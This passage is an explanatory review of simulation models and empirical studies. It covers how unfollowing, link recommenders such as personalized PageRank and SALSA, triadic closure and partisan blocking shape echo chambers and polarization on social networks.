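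Kataoka and colleagues also tried a version in which users have beliefs relevant to the issue, such as whether a new tram line would reduce traffic. Users listened only to people who were close to them in both opinion and belief. The average number of opinion echo chambers rose to 2.59, and together they held 86% of the users. Fewer people meet both conditions, so the population splits into more groups.

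### The comparison with Twitter in 2010

Sasahara and colleagues also compared their model with a network of political retweets from 2010. For this simulation they used random replacement, a tolerance of 0.65 and an influence parameter μ of only 0.015, which would have moved Karim from 0.2 to 0.2015 rather than to 0.25. They stopped the simulation when it was as segregated as the Twitter data, and they describe the model's predictions as consistent with the data.

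Segregation starts near zero in a random network and rises as users rewire their ties, so any run in which it rises far enough will match the data at some point. Because the simulation stops at that point, the match in segregation is built in, and only other similarities to the data can support the model.

The match also doesn't show whether the simulated Twitter's two camps would have lasted or merged if the run had continued. In the two-person models, a tolerance of 0.65 is wide enough for agreement on a fixed network, but not always when people cut ties readily. In similar simulations by Zhao and colleagues, some populations reached agreement with a tolerance of just 0.45.

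Different causes could produce the same segregation. If users only swap the accounts they follow and never change their opinions, evenly spread opinions lead to a segregation index of about 1 − ε/2, for a tolerance ε of at most 0.5. A tolerance of 0.1 gives an index of 0.95. Someone who saw only the network could attribute that value either to intolerant users with fixed opinions or to more tolerant users who influence each other. Users might also have joined Twitter to follow people whose politics they already shared, which could produce segregation without unfollowing or influence.

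Using retweets adds to the problem because the model's users drop and add follows. People often retweet what they agree with, so a retweet network can be much more segregated than the network of follows through which users see posts. In research by Conover and colleagues, cited by Zhao and colleagues, retweeting was associated with like-minded groups, while mentions helped maintain contact between camps.

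Even perfect records of who influenced whom might not be enough to estimate the parameters. In *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model*, Borile, Lenti and colleagues (2025) simulated a bounded-confidence model without rewiring, then tried to estimate its tolerance and strength of influence from the results. They assumed that the researcher knows everyone's starting opinion, every meeting and whether each meeting changed the participants' opinions. Their estimates of tolerance became accurate as the data grew, but their estimates of the strength of influence stayed too high. When they estimated both at once, several different combinations of values could each appear to fit the data better than any similar combination.

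Borile and colleagues suspect that the bias arises because only successful meetings carry information about the strength of influence. Frequent success is also a sign that opinions are converging, which is more likely when influence is strong. Researchers who work with retweets know none of what this exercise assumed was known, and they also have to account for unfollowing. The Twitter comparison therefore shows that influence and unfollowing could have produced a network like the one observed, but it cannot establish that they did.

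### When the new account comes from a recommended post

In Sasahara's model, users see posts only from accounts they follow. Zhao and colleagues add recommended posts, as in a For you feed. They simulate 500 users who follow 15 accounts on average and see ten recommended posts in addition to posts from those accounts. Concordant posts from both sources influence users equally, so an account can change the opinion of a user who doesn't follow it. When users unfollow a discordant account, they replace it with the author of a concordant recommended post.

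The main simulations use two recommenders. The opinion-based one selects the recent posts closest to the user's opinion. The structure-based one selects recent posts by people who share the most contacts with the user, regardless of opinion. Both are idealized; for example, the opinion-based recommender identifies each post's position without error.

The opinion-based recommender slows changes in users' opinions and makes suitable new ties easier to find. Suppose a user at 0.2 sees six concordant posts from followed accounts, with an average of 0.3. The user's opinion moves towards that average, which is 0.1 away. Adding ten recommended posts that average 0.2 lowers the overall average to 0.2375, less than 0.04 from the user's opinion. The same ten posts also offer ten agreeable replacements for any account the user wants to drop.

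Structural similarity is a weaker guide to opinion. If users form two equal camps and 90% of each user's follows stay within the camp, a contact two steps away is in the same camp with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, because both steps must either stay inside or cross over. Zhao and colleagues use this calculation in their analysis of a divided network. It implies that 18% of structure-based suggestions come from the other camp, compared with 10% of the user's own follows. Users still add only authors whose posts they find concordant, but they see more posts from the other camp. This difference disappears as the camps become completely separate.

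### Whether segregation or polarization comes first

A population can reach the same divided state in two ways. Opinions may split into camps while the network is still mixed, and users then cut the ties between camps. Or users may first form clusters with people who hold similar opinions, while opinions still cover the whole range, and the clusters then drift apart. Zhao and colleagues found that whether opinions or the network divides first depends mainly on how fast opinions change compared with ties.

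They illustrate this with two simulations that use random recommendations and a rewiring probability of 0.025 per step, so a user makes at most one swap every 40 steps on average. In the first simulation, the influence parameter is 0.05, and a user who faces a constant average opinion closes half the distance to it in about 14 steps. Few users have swapped even one account by then, so polarization comes first. In the second, the parameter is 0.005, and closing half the distance takes about 138 steps. That leaves time for three or four swaps among 15 follows, so segregation comes first.

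The number of ties matters too. In Kozma and Barrat's model, the time that people need to clear out contacts beyond their tolerance is roughly proportional to

k(1 − ε)/(wε)

where k is the average number of contacts and w is the rewiring rate. The factor 1 − ε reflects how many contacts are out of range, while the ε below the line reflects the chance that a random replacement is within range. People with five times as many contacts need about five times as long. With slow rewiring, opinions had usually settled into groups well before the network came apart. With very fast rewiring, people could replace all their unacceptable contacts before they had changed their own minds.

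To compare thousands of runs, Zhao and colleagues calculate a pathway index. They multiply each change in polarization by the homophily index at that moment and sum the results. If polarization rises from 0 to 1 while the homophily index is 0.9, the pathway index is 0.9, which indicates that segregation came first. The same rise at a homophily index of 0.2 gives a pathway index of 0.2. They use 0.6 as the threshold between the two routes.

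The formula as printed can give a negative value when a population polarizes for a while and then reaches consensus. If polarization rises at a homophily index of 0.2 and falls at 0.9, the result is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7, yet the paper reports high values for many runs that end in consensus. The calculation behind the results probably counts falls in the same way as rises.

Zhao and colleagues tested 1,024 combinations of settings, running each 36 times. The recommender affected the order most when opinions and ties changed at similar rates. In those cases, opinion-based recommendation shifted runs towards early segregation. When influence was much stronger than rewiring, opinion-based recommendation sometimes had the opposite effect. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to camps that merged abruptly after indirect contact.

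Many populations that ended in consensus first polarized into distant camps. Although opinion-based recommendation did worse on some other measures, it tended to prevent this temporary polarization when rewiring was at least as fast as influence. It also made users' surroundings more uniform early on, so an observer who looked only at homophily among connected users would have thought the network was in trouble, even though the population was moving towards consensus.

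The number of closed triads measures how tightly knit the final groups were. In a separate comparison with random recommendations, the structure-based recommender produced 60% more closed triads, as expected, since it suggests people with shared contacts. The opinion-based recommender has no such built-in tendency, but when segregation came first, it produced 7% more closed triads than the structure-based one. The number of closed triads differed between the two routes by 123% with opinion-based recommendation and by only 17% with structure-based recommendation. Users who sort themselves by opinion early have a long time to form ties within their group.

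### How reposting can turn consensus into division

In simulations where segregation came first, nearly all populations reached consensus without reposting, but a substantial share ended up divided when users could repost. This happened even though reposting carries posts to users who don't follow the author, which might be expected to connect people. Reposting changed little in simulations where polarization came first.

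Reposts can break ties between people who broadly agree. With the tolerance of 0.45 used in these simulations, a user with an opinion of 0.1 accepts an account whose owner is at 0.4. The owner accepts a post at 0.7 and reposts it. The user sees an opinion 0.6 away from their own and may unfollow the account, although its owner's opinion is well within range. Without the repost, the user would have kept following the account, and their opinion would have kept moving towards 0.4.

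Reposting can prompt users to swap one account for another late in a run, when they follow only people they agree with and would otherwise have no reason to rewire. Among runs in which segregation came first, those with reposting had 34% more swaps, and the swaps came 41% later on average, relative to the time each population took to settle. Ties between neighbouring clusters are especially likely to be cut, because the users they connect already differ by almost as much as they will tolerate. If users cut those ties before the clusters have merged, two slightly different opinions can become permanent.

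Zhao and colleagues focus more on how reposts affect opinions. With reposting, the average pull on users became weaker but varied much more between users. They liken opinions to balls rolling across a landscape that, without reposts, slopes smoothly towards one valley in the middle. Reposts make the ground rough, and slow-moving groups get stuck in hollows along the way. This explanation is compatible with the cutting of ties, and the simulations don't show how much each contributes.

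Reposting can also bring camps together. In one example with random recommendations and equal rates of influence and rewiring, the population split into two camps when nobody reposted. When users reposted a tenth of the time, enough posts passed between the camps through intermediaries that the camps eventually merged, although the population took about nine times as long to settle. The direction of the effect therefore depends on how quickly users change their opinions and ties.

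The choice of tolerance may exaggerate the effect of reposting. In preliminary runs, populations typically formed two camps at a tolerance of about 0.4, so Zhao and colleagues used 0.45 in the main simulations to let some populations reach consensus. Near the boundary between these outcomes, a small disturbance can determine whether a population splits or agrees. Zhao and colleagues did not repeat the comparison at other tolerances, where reposting might make much less difference.

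## What changes when an algorithm suggests the new account

The idealized recommender in the simulations by Zhao and colleagues uses people's opinions, but real account recommenders rely mostly on who follows whom and on what users do with posts. They can still suggest like-minded accounts, because existing ties tend to join similar people. In some simulations the recommender divides the network, while in others it only speeds up a division that users would have produced anyway.

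### Ranking candidates by their place in the network

The simplest recommendation method counts shared contacts. In a network of one-way follows, it scores a candidate by how many of the accounts the user follows also follow that candidate. *WTF* (2013), by Gupta, Goel and colleagues, describes Twitter's "Who to Follow" service and lists this among several methods that Twitter tested on a small share of its users.

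Personalized PageRank reaches further into the network. Imagine a walker who starts at the user and keeps moving to a random account that the current account follows. Before each move, there is a probability of 1 − d that the walker jumps back to the user instead. A candidate's score is the share of time the walker spends there:

p = d · A′p + (1 − d) · r

Here p lists the scores of all accounts, A′ holds the probabilities of moving from one account to another, and r has all its weight on the user. The smaller d is, the closer the walker stays to the user. Twitter estimated the scores by simulating these walks and counting the visits to each account.

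Twitter's preferred method adapted SALSA, an algorithm for ranking web pages. It first used a personalized walk to pick about 500 accounts near the user, which Gupta and colleagues call the user's "circle of trust". It treated these accounts as hubs and everyone they followed as authorities, then passed scores back and forth between the two groups. The method divided the user's score equally among the accounts the user followed, then divided each account's share equally among the hubs that followed it. After several rounds, the hubs with high scores were those that followed much the same accounts as the user. Twitter suggested the authorities with the highest scores, which were the accounts that these hubs followed.

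### Like-minded suggestions without data on opinions

Lena, an invented user, supports the road charge. She follows Ana and Ben, who also support it, and Cem, who opposes it. Ana follows Ben and Dora, and Ben follows Ana and Dora. Cem follows Finn and Gus. Dora supports the charge, while Finn and Gus oppose it. The three methods score Lena's candidates as follows:

| Candidate | Position on the charge | Shared contacts | Chance that a two-step walk ends there | SALSA score after one round trip |
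|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | For | 2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Finn | Against | 1 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Gus | Against | 1 | 1/6 | 0 |

For the SALSA column, Lena starts with a score of 1 and passes 1/3 each to Ana, Ben and Cem. Lena and Ben both follow Ana, so Ana splits her 1/3 between them and Ben receives 1/6. In the same way, Ana receives 1/6 from Ben. Only Lena follows Cem, so all of his 1/3 goes back to her. When the hubs pass their scores on again, Ana and Ben each give half of their 1/6 to Dora. Cem has no score as a hub, so Finn and Gus get nothing.

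All three methods rank Dora first without using anyone's opinion, so she would also come first if she opposed the charge. Lena gets a like-minded suggestion only because supporters in this network mostly follow other supporters. SALSA gives the sharpest result because it also accounts for how much each hub has in common with Lena. If Cem followed Ana as well, he would share a contact with Lena, and Finn and Gus would each score 1/27.

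### What platforms disclose

Platforms now publish partial lists of what goes into their suggestions. Meta's list for Facebook users in the United States includes the number of friends two people share, relative to their total number of friends. The system also predicts whether the other person will accept a request, using signals such as how many requests that person has pending. Instagram considers followers of accounts the user already follows, popular accounts in the user's region and accounts on topics the user has recently engaged with, among others.

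According to X's *Account Recommendations*, X finds accounts to suggest through uploaded address books, location, language, likes, reposts and profile views, among other signals. It ranks them by how likely the user is to follow and engage with them. X also factors in unfollows, mutes and blocks when ranking, so cutting a tie on X can change later suggestions, as it can on Instagram.

None of these lists includes political opinion, but likes and reposts can reveal it. In *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) used suggestions that volunteers in France had received to infer that X's system arranges users in an order close to their left–right positions.

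### Does triadic closure amplify homophily?

A user who accepts a friend of a friend closes a triangle. In *Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks*, Asikainen, Iñiguez and colleagues (2018) model what happens when people also prefer their own group. Each person belongs permanently to one of two groups. At each step, a random person meets a candidate, who is a friend of a friend with probability c and otherwise a random member of the population. The person accepts a candidate from their own group with probability s and one from the other group with probability 1 − s. If they accept, they drop a random contact.

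If the groups are equal in size and a share T of everyone's ties stays within the group, the two-step calculation that Zhao and colleagues used applies here too. A friend of a friend belongs to one's own group with probability

T² + (1 − T)²

Suppose that people accept 70% of candidates from their own group and 30% of the others. If they meet all candidates at random, half of the candidates come from their own group, and T, the share of ties within groups, settles at 70%. Now suppose that 80% of candidates are friends of friends and the rest are still met at random. At T = 0.7, the formula gives 58% own-group candidates among friends of friends, which makes 56% overall. After people choose, 75% of new ties are within the group. That raises T, which in turn raises the share of own-group candidates, and the network settles at about 83%. If people meet only friends of friends, even a moderate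 preference eventually separates the groups completely.

Triadic closure cannot keep a network segregated without some preference for one's own group. If 90% of ties were within groups and people accepted every friend of a friend, only 82% of the new ties would be within groups, and the network would gradually mix.

Asikainen and colleagues also fitted the model to links between 1,224 political blogs from 2005. To explain how strongly liberals and conservatives linked to their own side, s would have to be about 0.9 if bloggers found none of their links through triadic closure, but only about 0.66 if they found all of them that way. The data don't show what share of links came from triadic closure, and the estimates assume that the network had settled and that nothing else influenced it. But the gap is wide enough to show that observed homophily is a poor measure of what people prefer.

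Abebe, Immorlica and colleagues (2022) reach almost the opposite conclusion in *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation*. They prove that in a large random network with homophily, connecting a random pair of people who share a contact raises the share of ties between groups. This is again because friends of friends are more mixed than existing contacts. But with two groups of equal size, a tie between random people would cross groups half the time. Suggesting friends of friends therefore leaves a network more integrated than suggesting nobody, but less integrated than suggesting strangers.

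The two papers also differ in that Asikainen and colleagues let people filter friends of friends by group, while Abebe and colleagues assume that all pairs with a shared contact are equally likely to connect. When Abebe and colleagues applied their assumption to a variant of the Asikainen model, triadic closure reduced segregation there too. So the effect of a friend-of-a-friend suggestion depends heavily on whether users turn down people from other groups.

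### Polarization from shared contacts alone

Both of these models keep groups fixed, so they concern segregation and cannot show whether opinions divide. Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021), in *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, let opinions change along with ties. Their recommender favours people with many shared contacts, and the population can polarize even though nobody adds or drops a contact because of an opinion. On the University of Amsterdam's website, they explain that such suggestions produce tight-knit communities, or "inadvertent echo chambers", which can sustain diverging opinions because their members encounter few outside views.

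Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, extend this work, and their description shows how separation turns into polarization. After everyone has replaced one contact, all users update their opinions at once:

new opinion = γ × old opinion + K × average of tanh(α × contact's opinion)

The function tanh runs from −1 to 1 and levels off at both ends, which limits the influence of contacts with extreme views. With γ = 0.99, a user's opinion shrinks by 1% at each step unless contacts reinforce it. The other main settings are K = 0.1 and α = 0.3, and opinions stay between −10 and 10.

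Suppose a user and all their contacts are at 2. The user's old opinion shrinks to 1.98 and the contacts add about 0.05, so the user ends up slightly above 2, although everybody already agreed. If half the contacts were at 2 and half at −2, their influences would cancel out and the user would drift to 1.98. Users therefore become more extreme among like-minded contacts and more moderate among mixed ones. A unanimous group keeps moving outwards until it reaches about 9.95, where reinforcement and forgetting balance.

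In the bounded-confidence models, by contrast, users whose contacts all share their exact opinion don't change it. Segregation can preserve differences between groups in these models, but it doesn't make the groups more extreme. Whether an inadvertent echo chamber radicalizes its members therefore depends on the assumption about influence, not on the recommender.

Santos and colleagues also simulated populations in which some people react to opposing views by moving further away from them. Connecting people who shared few contacts still moderated opinions in these populations.

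### Mixing shared contacts with shared opinions

Dantas Franco and colleagues combine two kinds of similarity in one recommender. A user receives candidate j with probability

ρH + (1 − ρ)S

where H is the candidate's share of all opinion similarity, S is their share of all structural similarity, and ρ is the weight on opinion. If ρ = 0, the rule for changing ties is the one Santos and colleagues used. Users accept every suggestion and drop a random contact to make room.

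Each kind of similarity has an exponent that sets how strongly the recommender favours the best matches. Suppose one candidate has 1 shared contact and another has 4. Ignoring a small amount of noise, an exponent of 1 gives weights of 1 and 4, so the recommender picks the two candidates 20% and 80% of the time. An exponent of 2 squares the weights to 1 and 16, which gives about 6% and 94%. With an exponent of 0.5, the split is about 33% to 67%.

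Opinion similarity works the same way, except that smaller distances get larger weights. If the candidate with 1 shared contact is 0.1 away from the user's opinion and the one with 4 is 0.4 away, the two criteria favour different candidates. With exponents of 2, the first candidate's chance of selection is 94% based on opinion alone and 72% under the mixture at ρ = 0.75.

The exponent helps to reconcile the Santos result with the finding that triadic closure alone cannot sustain homophily. Choosing a random friend of a friend corresponds roughly to an exponent of 1. In two equal camps with 90% of ties inside, 82% of such suggestions stay within the camp, so segregation falls. With an exponent of 2, and if all candidates in a camp have about the same number of shared contacts with the user, the share becomes

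0.82² / (0.82² + 0.18²) ≈ 95%

The new ties are then more segregated than the old ones, even though nobody has any preference. If only 70% of existing ties are inside the camps, the same calculation puts about 66% of new ties there, so segregation falls. By this rough estimate, a recommender that strongly favours shared contacts deepens a division only when the division is already large.

The simulations show a similar threshold. With both exponents at 0.5, everyone ended up on the same side of the issue. Polarization appeared at exponents near 1 when the recommender gave more weight to opinion, but required exponents above 1 when it gave more weight to shared contacts.

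Strong similarity of either kind broke up the network, but in different ways. With both exponents at 3 and ρ = 0.75, the population split into two separate camps of about equal size. With ρ = 0.25, most people joined one tightly connected majority, and many small opposing communities split off. Although the network was in more pieces in the second case, polarization was lower, partly because the camps were unequal in size.

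Dantas Franco and colleagues then kept the effect of opinion similarity strong and weakened the effect of structural similarity by giving it an exponent below 1. When ρ was between about 0.5 and 0.75, two camps of similar size stayed connected, and opinions were on average the least extreme. One side took over when opinion had less weight, while the camps grew apart and became more extreme when it had more.

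The low point comes from the opinion rule, under which ties between camps let opposing influences cancel out, while complete agreement pushes everyone to one extreme. Dantas Franco and colleagues did not test other opinion rules, so it's unclear whether a little structural similarity would help if agreement didn't radicalize people.

### Networks that are already sorted

Most networks already have some structure and homophily when a recommender starts to work on them. In *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*, Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2021) separately vary how often users in the starting network share their community's prevailing opinion and how many ties stay inside communities. For example, a running club could have many internal ties but a wide range of opinions on the road charge.

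Each simulation has 400 users and about 5,500 follows. A user who accepts a suggestion unfollows a random account. The recommender stops after about 2,200 suggestions, and opinions keep changing on the final network. Opinions change by a bounded-confidence rule with a tolerance of 0.4 on the scale used for Ines. In a second version, users learn whether a factual claim is true by pooling evidence, like doctors who try a new drug and share their results. Cinus and colleagues ran each setting 500 times and compared every run with one that began from the same network but had no recommender.

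Cinus and colleagues used two measures. The first is the correlation between users' opinions and the average opinion of the accounts they follow, which captures opinion homogeneity. The second uses random walks through the network to test how easily one can get from one side of the issue to the other. If 90% of the walks that end on each side also began there, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.8, and if only half did, it is 0. They call this second measure polarization, but in the terms used here it measures segregation. Neither measure shows how far apart opinions are in the whole population.

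All the recommenders increased homogeneity when users mostly shared their community's opinion and fewer than 30% of ties stayed inside communities. Personalized PageRank gave these changes under bounded confidence:

| Users who take their community's opinion | Ties inside communities | Change in homogeneity | Change in segregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | −0.03 | +0.13 |
| 80% | 5% | +0.08 | +0.13 |
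| 20% | 95% | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| 80% | 95% | 0.00 | +0.02 |

The paper's best-known conclusion is that recommenders strengthen echo chambers only where there is considerable initial homophily. This holds for homogeneity, although an increase of 0.08 is modest on a scale from −1 to 1. But segregation rose by 0.13 whether initial homophily was high or low. Both effects nearly vanished when 95% of ties were already inside communities, since there was little left to separate.

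Personalized PageRank and SALSA generally increased segregation, while a method based on shared contacts slightly reduced it in most networks. Cinus and colleagues suspect that the random walks used by the first two methods favour candidates from the user's wider community, while the shared-contacts method uses only immediate neighbours. But in some already divided networks, personalized PageRank and SALSA reduced homogeneity because they could suggest distant people, which mixed the communities.

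### When people can reach only friends of friends

Platforms influence both the pool of candidates for a new tie and how they are ranked. Veider and colleagues study the pool in a voter model with two opinions. They simulate 100 people, half holding each opinion. As in Holme and Newman's model, people either copy a contact's opinion or move a tie to somebody who shares their own. The new contact can be any like-minded person under global rewiring, but must also be a friend of a friend under local rewiring. If local rewiring offers no suitable candidate, people keep their existing tie.

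Under both rules, connected people nearly always end up agreeing. With frequent global rewiring, they form two groups of almost equal size. Local rewiring produces many smaller groups and leaves many people with no contacts. The effect is strongest when the starting network is highly clustered, meaning that many of a person's contacts also know each other. In that case, the most common group size is about 8% of the population, or eight people.

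Under the local rule, the fragments last because people cannot leave them. Once a group has broken away, all its members' friends of friends are inside it. Somebody who has lost every contact has no friends of friends, and nobody else can reach them. Under the global rule, people can still connect to like-minded members of another group, so fragments with the same opinion can merge.

Local rewiring also leaves the population more evenly split between the two opinions, because isolated groups keep opinions that might otherwise die out. Veider and colleagues state the reverse in their conclusion, but their results clearly show a more even split with local rewiring.

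The model probably exaggerates how far suggestions could break up a real network. Users also discover accounts through search, reposts and recommended posts. Instagram's suggestions can include accounts popular in the user's region, and X's can include people from the user's address book. Even a few ties from such sources could reconnect the fragments.

### Does the recommender cause the division or speed it up?

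The models differ in three assumptions at once, which makes their results hard to compare directly:

| Model | Whom users drop | Whom they add | How opinions change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sasahara and colleagues | An account behind a discordant post | A random user, a reposted author or a like-minded user | Towards the average of concordant posts | Similar echo chambers in all three cases, but faster with recommendations |
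| Asikainen and colleagues | A random contact | A friend of a friend or a random person, preferably from their own group | They don't | Triadic closure amplifies a preference for one's own group |
| Santos and colleagues | A random contact | Someone with many shared contacts | Agreement among contacts reinforces them | Polarization without any selection by opinion |
| Dantas Franco and colleagues | A random contact | Someone similar in contacts, opinion or both | Agreement among contacts reinforces them | Two camps, a majority with fragments, or moderate coexistence |
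| Cinus and colleagues | A random account | A suggestion based on the network or on opinion | Towards accounts within the tolerance, or by pooling evidence | More homogeneity if users start out homophilous but not segregated |
| Veider and colleagues | A random contact | A like-minded person from anywhere or a like-minded friend of a friend | By copying a random contact | Two large groups or many small ones |

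Much of the disagreement between models comes from their assumptions about whom users unfollow. In Sasahara's model, selective unfollowing produces echo chambers even when replacements are random, so a recommender mainly speeds up the process. In models where users unfollow at random, they lose like-minded and opposing contacts alike, so the network stays or becomes mixed unless something favours similar people among the new contacts. A recommender that does this can therefore cause segregation in these models.

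Cinus and colleagues tested this assumption by making users more likely to drop accounts whose opinions were further from their own. The recommendations still came from personalized PageRank, which ignores opinion. In the network with 80% initial homophily and few ties inside communities, the increase in homogeneity under bounded confidence rose from 0.08 to 0.76. In the one with 20% initial homophily, a small decrease became an increase of 0.64. So initial homophily is not needed for homogeneity to increase when users themselves select by opinion.

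This test doesn't show how much of the increase came from the recommender. In the runs without a recommender, nobody changed any ties, so the figure of 0.76 combines the effects of the suggestions and selective unfollowing. Separating them would require runs with the same unfollowing rule but random replacements, which Cinus and colleagues don't report.

The opinion rule also determines how much of the division a recommender can cause. Dantas Franco and colleagues chose settings under which any connected network reaches agreement if its ties stay fixed or change at random, so any lasting division in their simulations must come from the recommender. In bounded-confidence models with a low tolerance, opinions split even if nobody changes a tie, so a recommender cannot be the only cause. In Veider's model, as in other two-opinion voter models, rewiring can only preserve a division that exists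 from the start.

*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024) describes simulations in which people are more receptive to opinions like their own. When this bias was strong, polarization rose less with any of the recommenders than with the bias alone, because suggestions often brought users more varied contacts. Like triadic closure, a recommender can produce less division than people's own choices but more than random suggestions.

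A recommender may also speed up polarization simply by showing people more posts. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026), where language models simulate the users, recommendations increase polarization, but users with recommendations also see more posts at each step. When the researchers matched the number of posts, the difference shrank but did not disappear, so part of the apparent effect of choosing similar content came from the number of posts.

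According to *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (2024), earlier research on how friend recommenders affect polarization used only simulations. Simulations can show what happens if users unfollow accounts at random or because of their opinions, but only data on real users can show which of these users actually do.

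## Which accounts people unfollow, unfriend and block

Simulated users drop accounts either at random or because they disagree with them. Real users fall between the two. Most of the unfollowing that people have described to researchers had nothing to do with politics, but people are more willing to cut off or block political opponents than allies.

### How often people unfollow, and whom

Twitter offered no record of unfollows, so *Fragile Online Relationship* (Kwak, Chun and Moon, 2011) compared daily snapshots of who followed whom among up to 1.2 million Korean-speaking users over 51 days in the summer of 2010. About 30% of users unfollowed somebody in that time, or 43% of those who changed any tie. The paper reports an 11.4% chance that a randomly chosen follow ended, but its other figures imply about 7% (7.3 million unfollows among 104 million follows). *Mining Unfollow Behavior in Large-Scale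 Online Social Networks via Spatial-Temporal Interaction* (2019) found that 2.5% of ties broke at least once and 40% of users unfollowed somebody in a month of microblog data from 2012.

Mutual follows lasted longer. In the Korean data, a one-way follow had a 12.3% chance of ending, compared with 5.3% for a mutual one. Once one person in a mutual pair had unfollowed, the chance that the other did too rose to 23.5%. Users were also less likely to unfollow accounts they had followed long ago and accounts whose posts they had retweeted or marked as favourites. Kwak, Moon and Lee, in *More of a Receiver Than a Giver* (2012), add that people appreciate acknowledgement even when communication is almost entirely one-way.

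Users were also less likely to unfollow someone the more their contacts overlapped, although the chance rose slightly at first as overlap in the accounts they followed increased. A later study, summarized in *Link Prediction in Social Networks* (2014), also found that unfollowing was less likely when two users followed each other or followed the same accounts.

If ties between users with few shared contacts break more easily, a network could divide by opinion even if nobody cares about opinions. In the earlier example of two equal camps with 90% of ties inside them, two users from opposite camps share only about a fifth as many contacts as two users from the same camp (0.18 compared with 0.82). The ties between the camps would therefore break first.

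Kwak and colleagues also interviewed 22 users about 73 accounts they had unfollowed. The most common complaint was posting too much in a short time, which interviewees made about 39 of the accounts. They found the topics of 14 accounts uninteresting and unfollowed 11 for posting mundane details of daily life. They unfollowed eight over political tweets, but only three of these had expressed opposing political views. One interviewee had joined Twitter to read a particular politician's tweets, then unfollowed the politician for tweeting too often.

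The interviews covered only 22 people in one country, but research with more data also links posting volume to unfollowing. *The Bursty Dynamics of the Twitter Information Network* (2014) reports that users who tweet too much or too little tend to lose more followers. The interviewees complained that a burst of tweets pushed other people's tweets off the timeline. A feed algorithm can hold back some of a prolific account's posts, so this reason for unfollowing may matter less today.

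### Cutting off a friend who shares a false story

Surveys can capture unfollowing that leaves no public trace. *Partisan Blocking* (Kaiser, Vaccari and Chadwick, 2022) cites a 2020 study by Merten of survey data from 36 countries, in which about a fifth of social media users had unfollowed or blocked accounts because of what those accounts posted. That includes objectionable posts of every kind, so the share who did it over politics is presumably smaller. *The Dynamics of (Not) Unfollowing Misinformation Spreaders* (2024) cites research in which liberals were more likely than others to report political unfriending.

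People who dropped a political opponent may have done so because the opponent posted something offensive or false. Kaiser and colleagues therefore kept the post the same and varied who shared it. In October 2020, they asked 968 social media users in Germany to think of a real friend from their online networks, randomly assigning them to choose either a left-wing or a right-wing friend. Participants typed the friend's first name, then saw a mock newsfeed in which that friend shared an invented news story about rent control or access to higher education. The story was either moderately plausible (an expert committee wanted to let landlords raise rents for new tenants by up to 12%) or implausible (the government planned to allow 50%).

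Participants then rated their intention to block or unfollow the friend on a scale from 1 to 6. The average was 2.09, so most had little intention of doing either. The intention was about half a point stronger, or 0.42 standard deviations, when the friend was on the other side politically. It was 0.29 standard deviations stronger when the story was implausible than when it was plausible.

Participants were more willing to punish a political opponent than an ally for sharing the story, even though they found it about equally credible whoever shared it. Kaiser and colleagues had expected participants to forgive allies more because they would find the story more credible coming from an ally.

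Only left-wing participants made this distinction, with a difference of 0.63 standard deviations, and it was largest on the far left. Kaiser and colleagues suggest that left-wing users may have learned to block opponents because right-wing users share more misinformation. The difference could also reflect how people regard the AfD and Die Linke, the parties at the two ends of the German parliament. Most participants who had to pick a right-wing friend chose an AfD supporter, and most who had to pick a left-wing friend chose a Die Linke supporter.

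The experiment also can't show whether misinformation mattered to the political difference, because no friend shared a true story. Participants might have been just as willing to cut ties with a political opponent who shared an accurate story. The experiment also measured only intentions, and it is much easier to say you would cut ties with a friend than to do it.

### Blocking strangers from the other party

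Martel, Mosleh and colleagues (2024), in *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*, measured whether people actually blocked accounts, though the accounts belonged to strangers. They created ten human-looking bot accounts, five Democratic and five Republican, which retweeted news outlets from their own side, such as MSNBC or Fox News. In December 2020, the bots followed 2,010 Twitter users who had used a Trump or Biden campaign hashtag. The researchers randomly assigned each user a bot that supported either the same party or the opposing one, then checked whether the user blocked the bot or followed it back.

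Users were about 12 times as likely to block a bot from the opposing party as one from their own. The difference was 5.7 percentage points, which implies blocking rates of roughly 6% and 0.5%. The ratio was 26 to 1 among Democrats and about 3 to 1 among Republicans.

A second experiment, from March to May 2022, added politically neutral bots. Martel and colleagues report differences and ratios, from which these approximate rates follow:

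| Bot's politics | Users who blocked it | Users who followed it back |
|---|---|---|
| Same party as the user | 1.5% | 17% |
| Neutral | 2% | 12% |
| Opposing party | 9% | 4.5% |

The paper reports a sample of 2,003 users, but its regressions appear to use 4,000 observations. With either number, the effect of party on blocking is far too large to be due to chance.

Martel and colleagues conclude that blocking opponents is at least as important for political sorting as connecting with allies. They point out that users were about four times as likely to block an opponent as a neutral account, but only 1.47 times as likely to follow back an ally as a neutral account. But ratios exaggerate differences in rare behaviour. Users were about 7 percentage points more likely to block an opponent than an ally, and about 13 points more likely to follow back an ally than an opponent. About nine in ten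 users did not block a stranger who openly supported the other party and had just followed them.

Blocking also differs from what happens in the simulations, where users drop accounts whose posts they read. These users blocked an account that had followed them, which removed a follower but didn't change whom they followed. It also prevented future contact, which may be what people wanted. Across two survey experiments, 96 of 1,240 participants chose to block a profile that had supposedly just followed them. The most common reason, given by 27% of those who blocked, was that they never wanted to see its posts. Only about 5% wanted to hide their own posts from it.

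Martel and colleagues suspect that Democrats blocked opponents more in the field experiments because of what the Republican bots retweeted, which was of lower quality, more slanted and slightly more toxic than the Democratic bots' material. They base this on one of the surveys, in which 606 Twitter users saw profiles that stated a party but showed no posts. These users were about three times as likely to block an opponent as a neutral account, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. In a separate survey of 3,057 people, Democrats were more likely to say they would block someone for false, nasty or hateful posts, while Republicans were more likely to say so about "woke" posts and posts that question the existence of God.

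This explanation doesn't easily fit the German experiment, in which friends on both sides shared the same stories and only left-wing participants penalized opponents. But participants might have been thinking of those friends' earlier posts.

All the bots looked like white men, and the users were politically active. Both field experiments also took place before Twitter changed owners.

### Whom Bluesky users block

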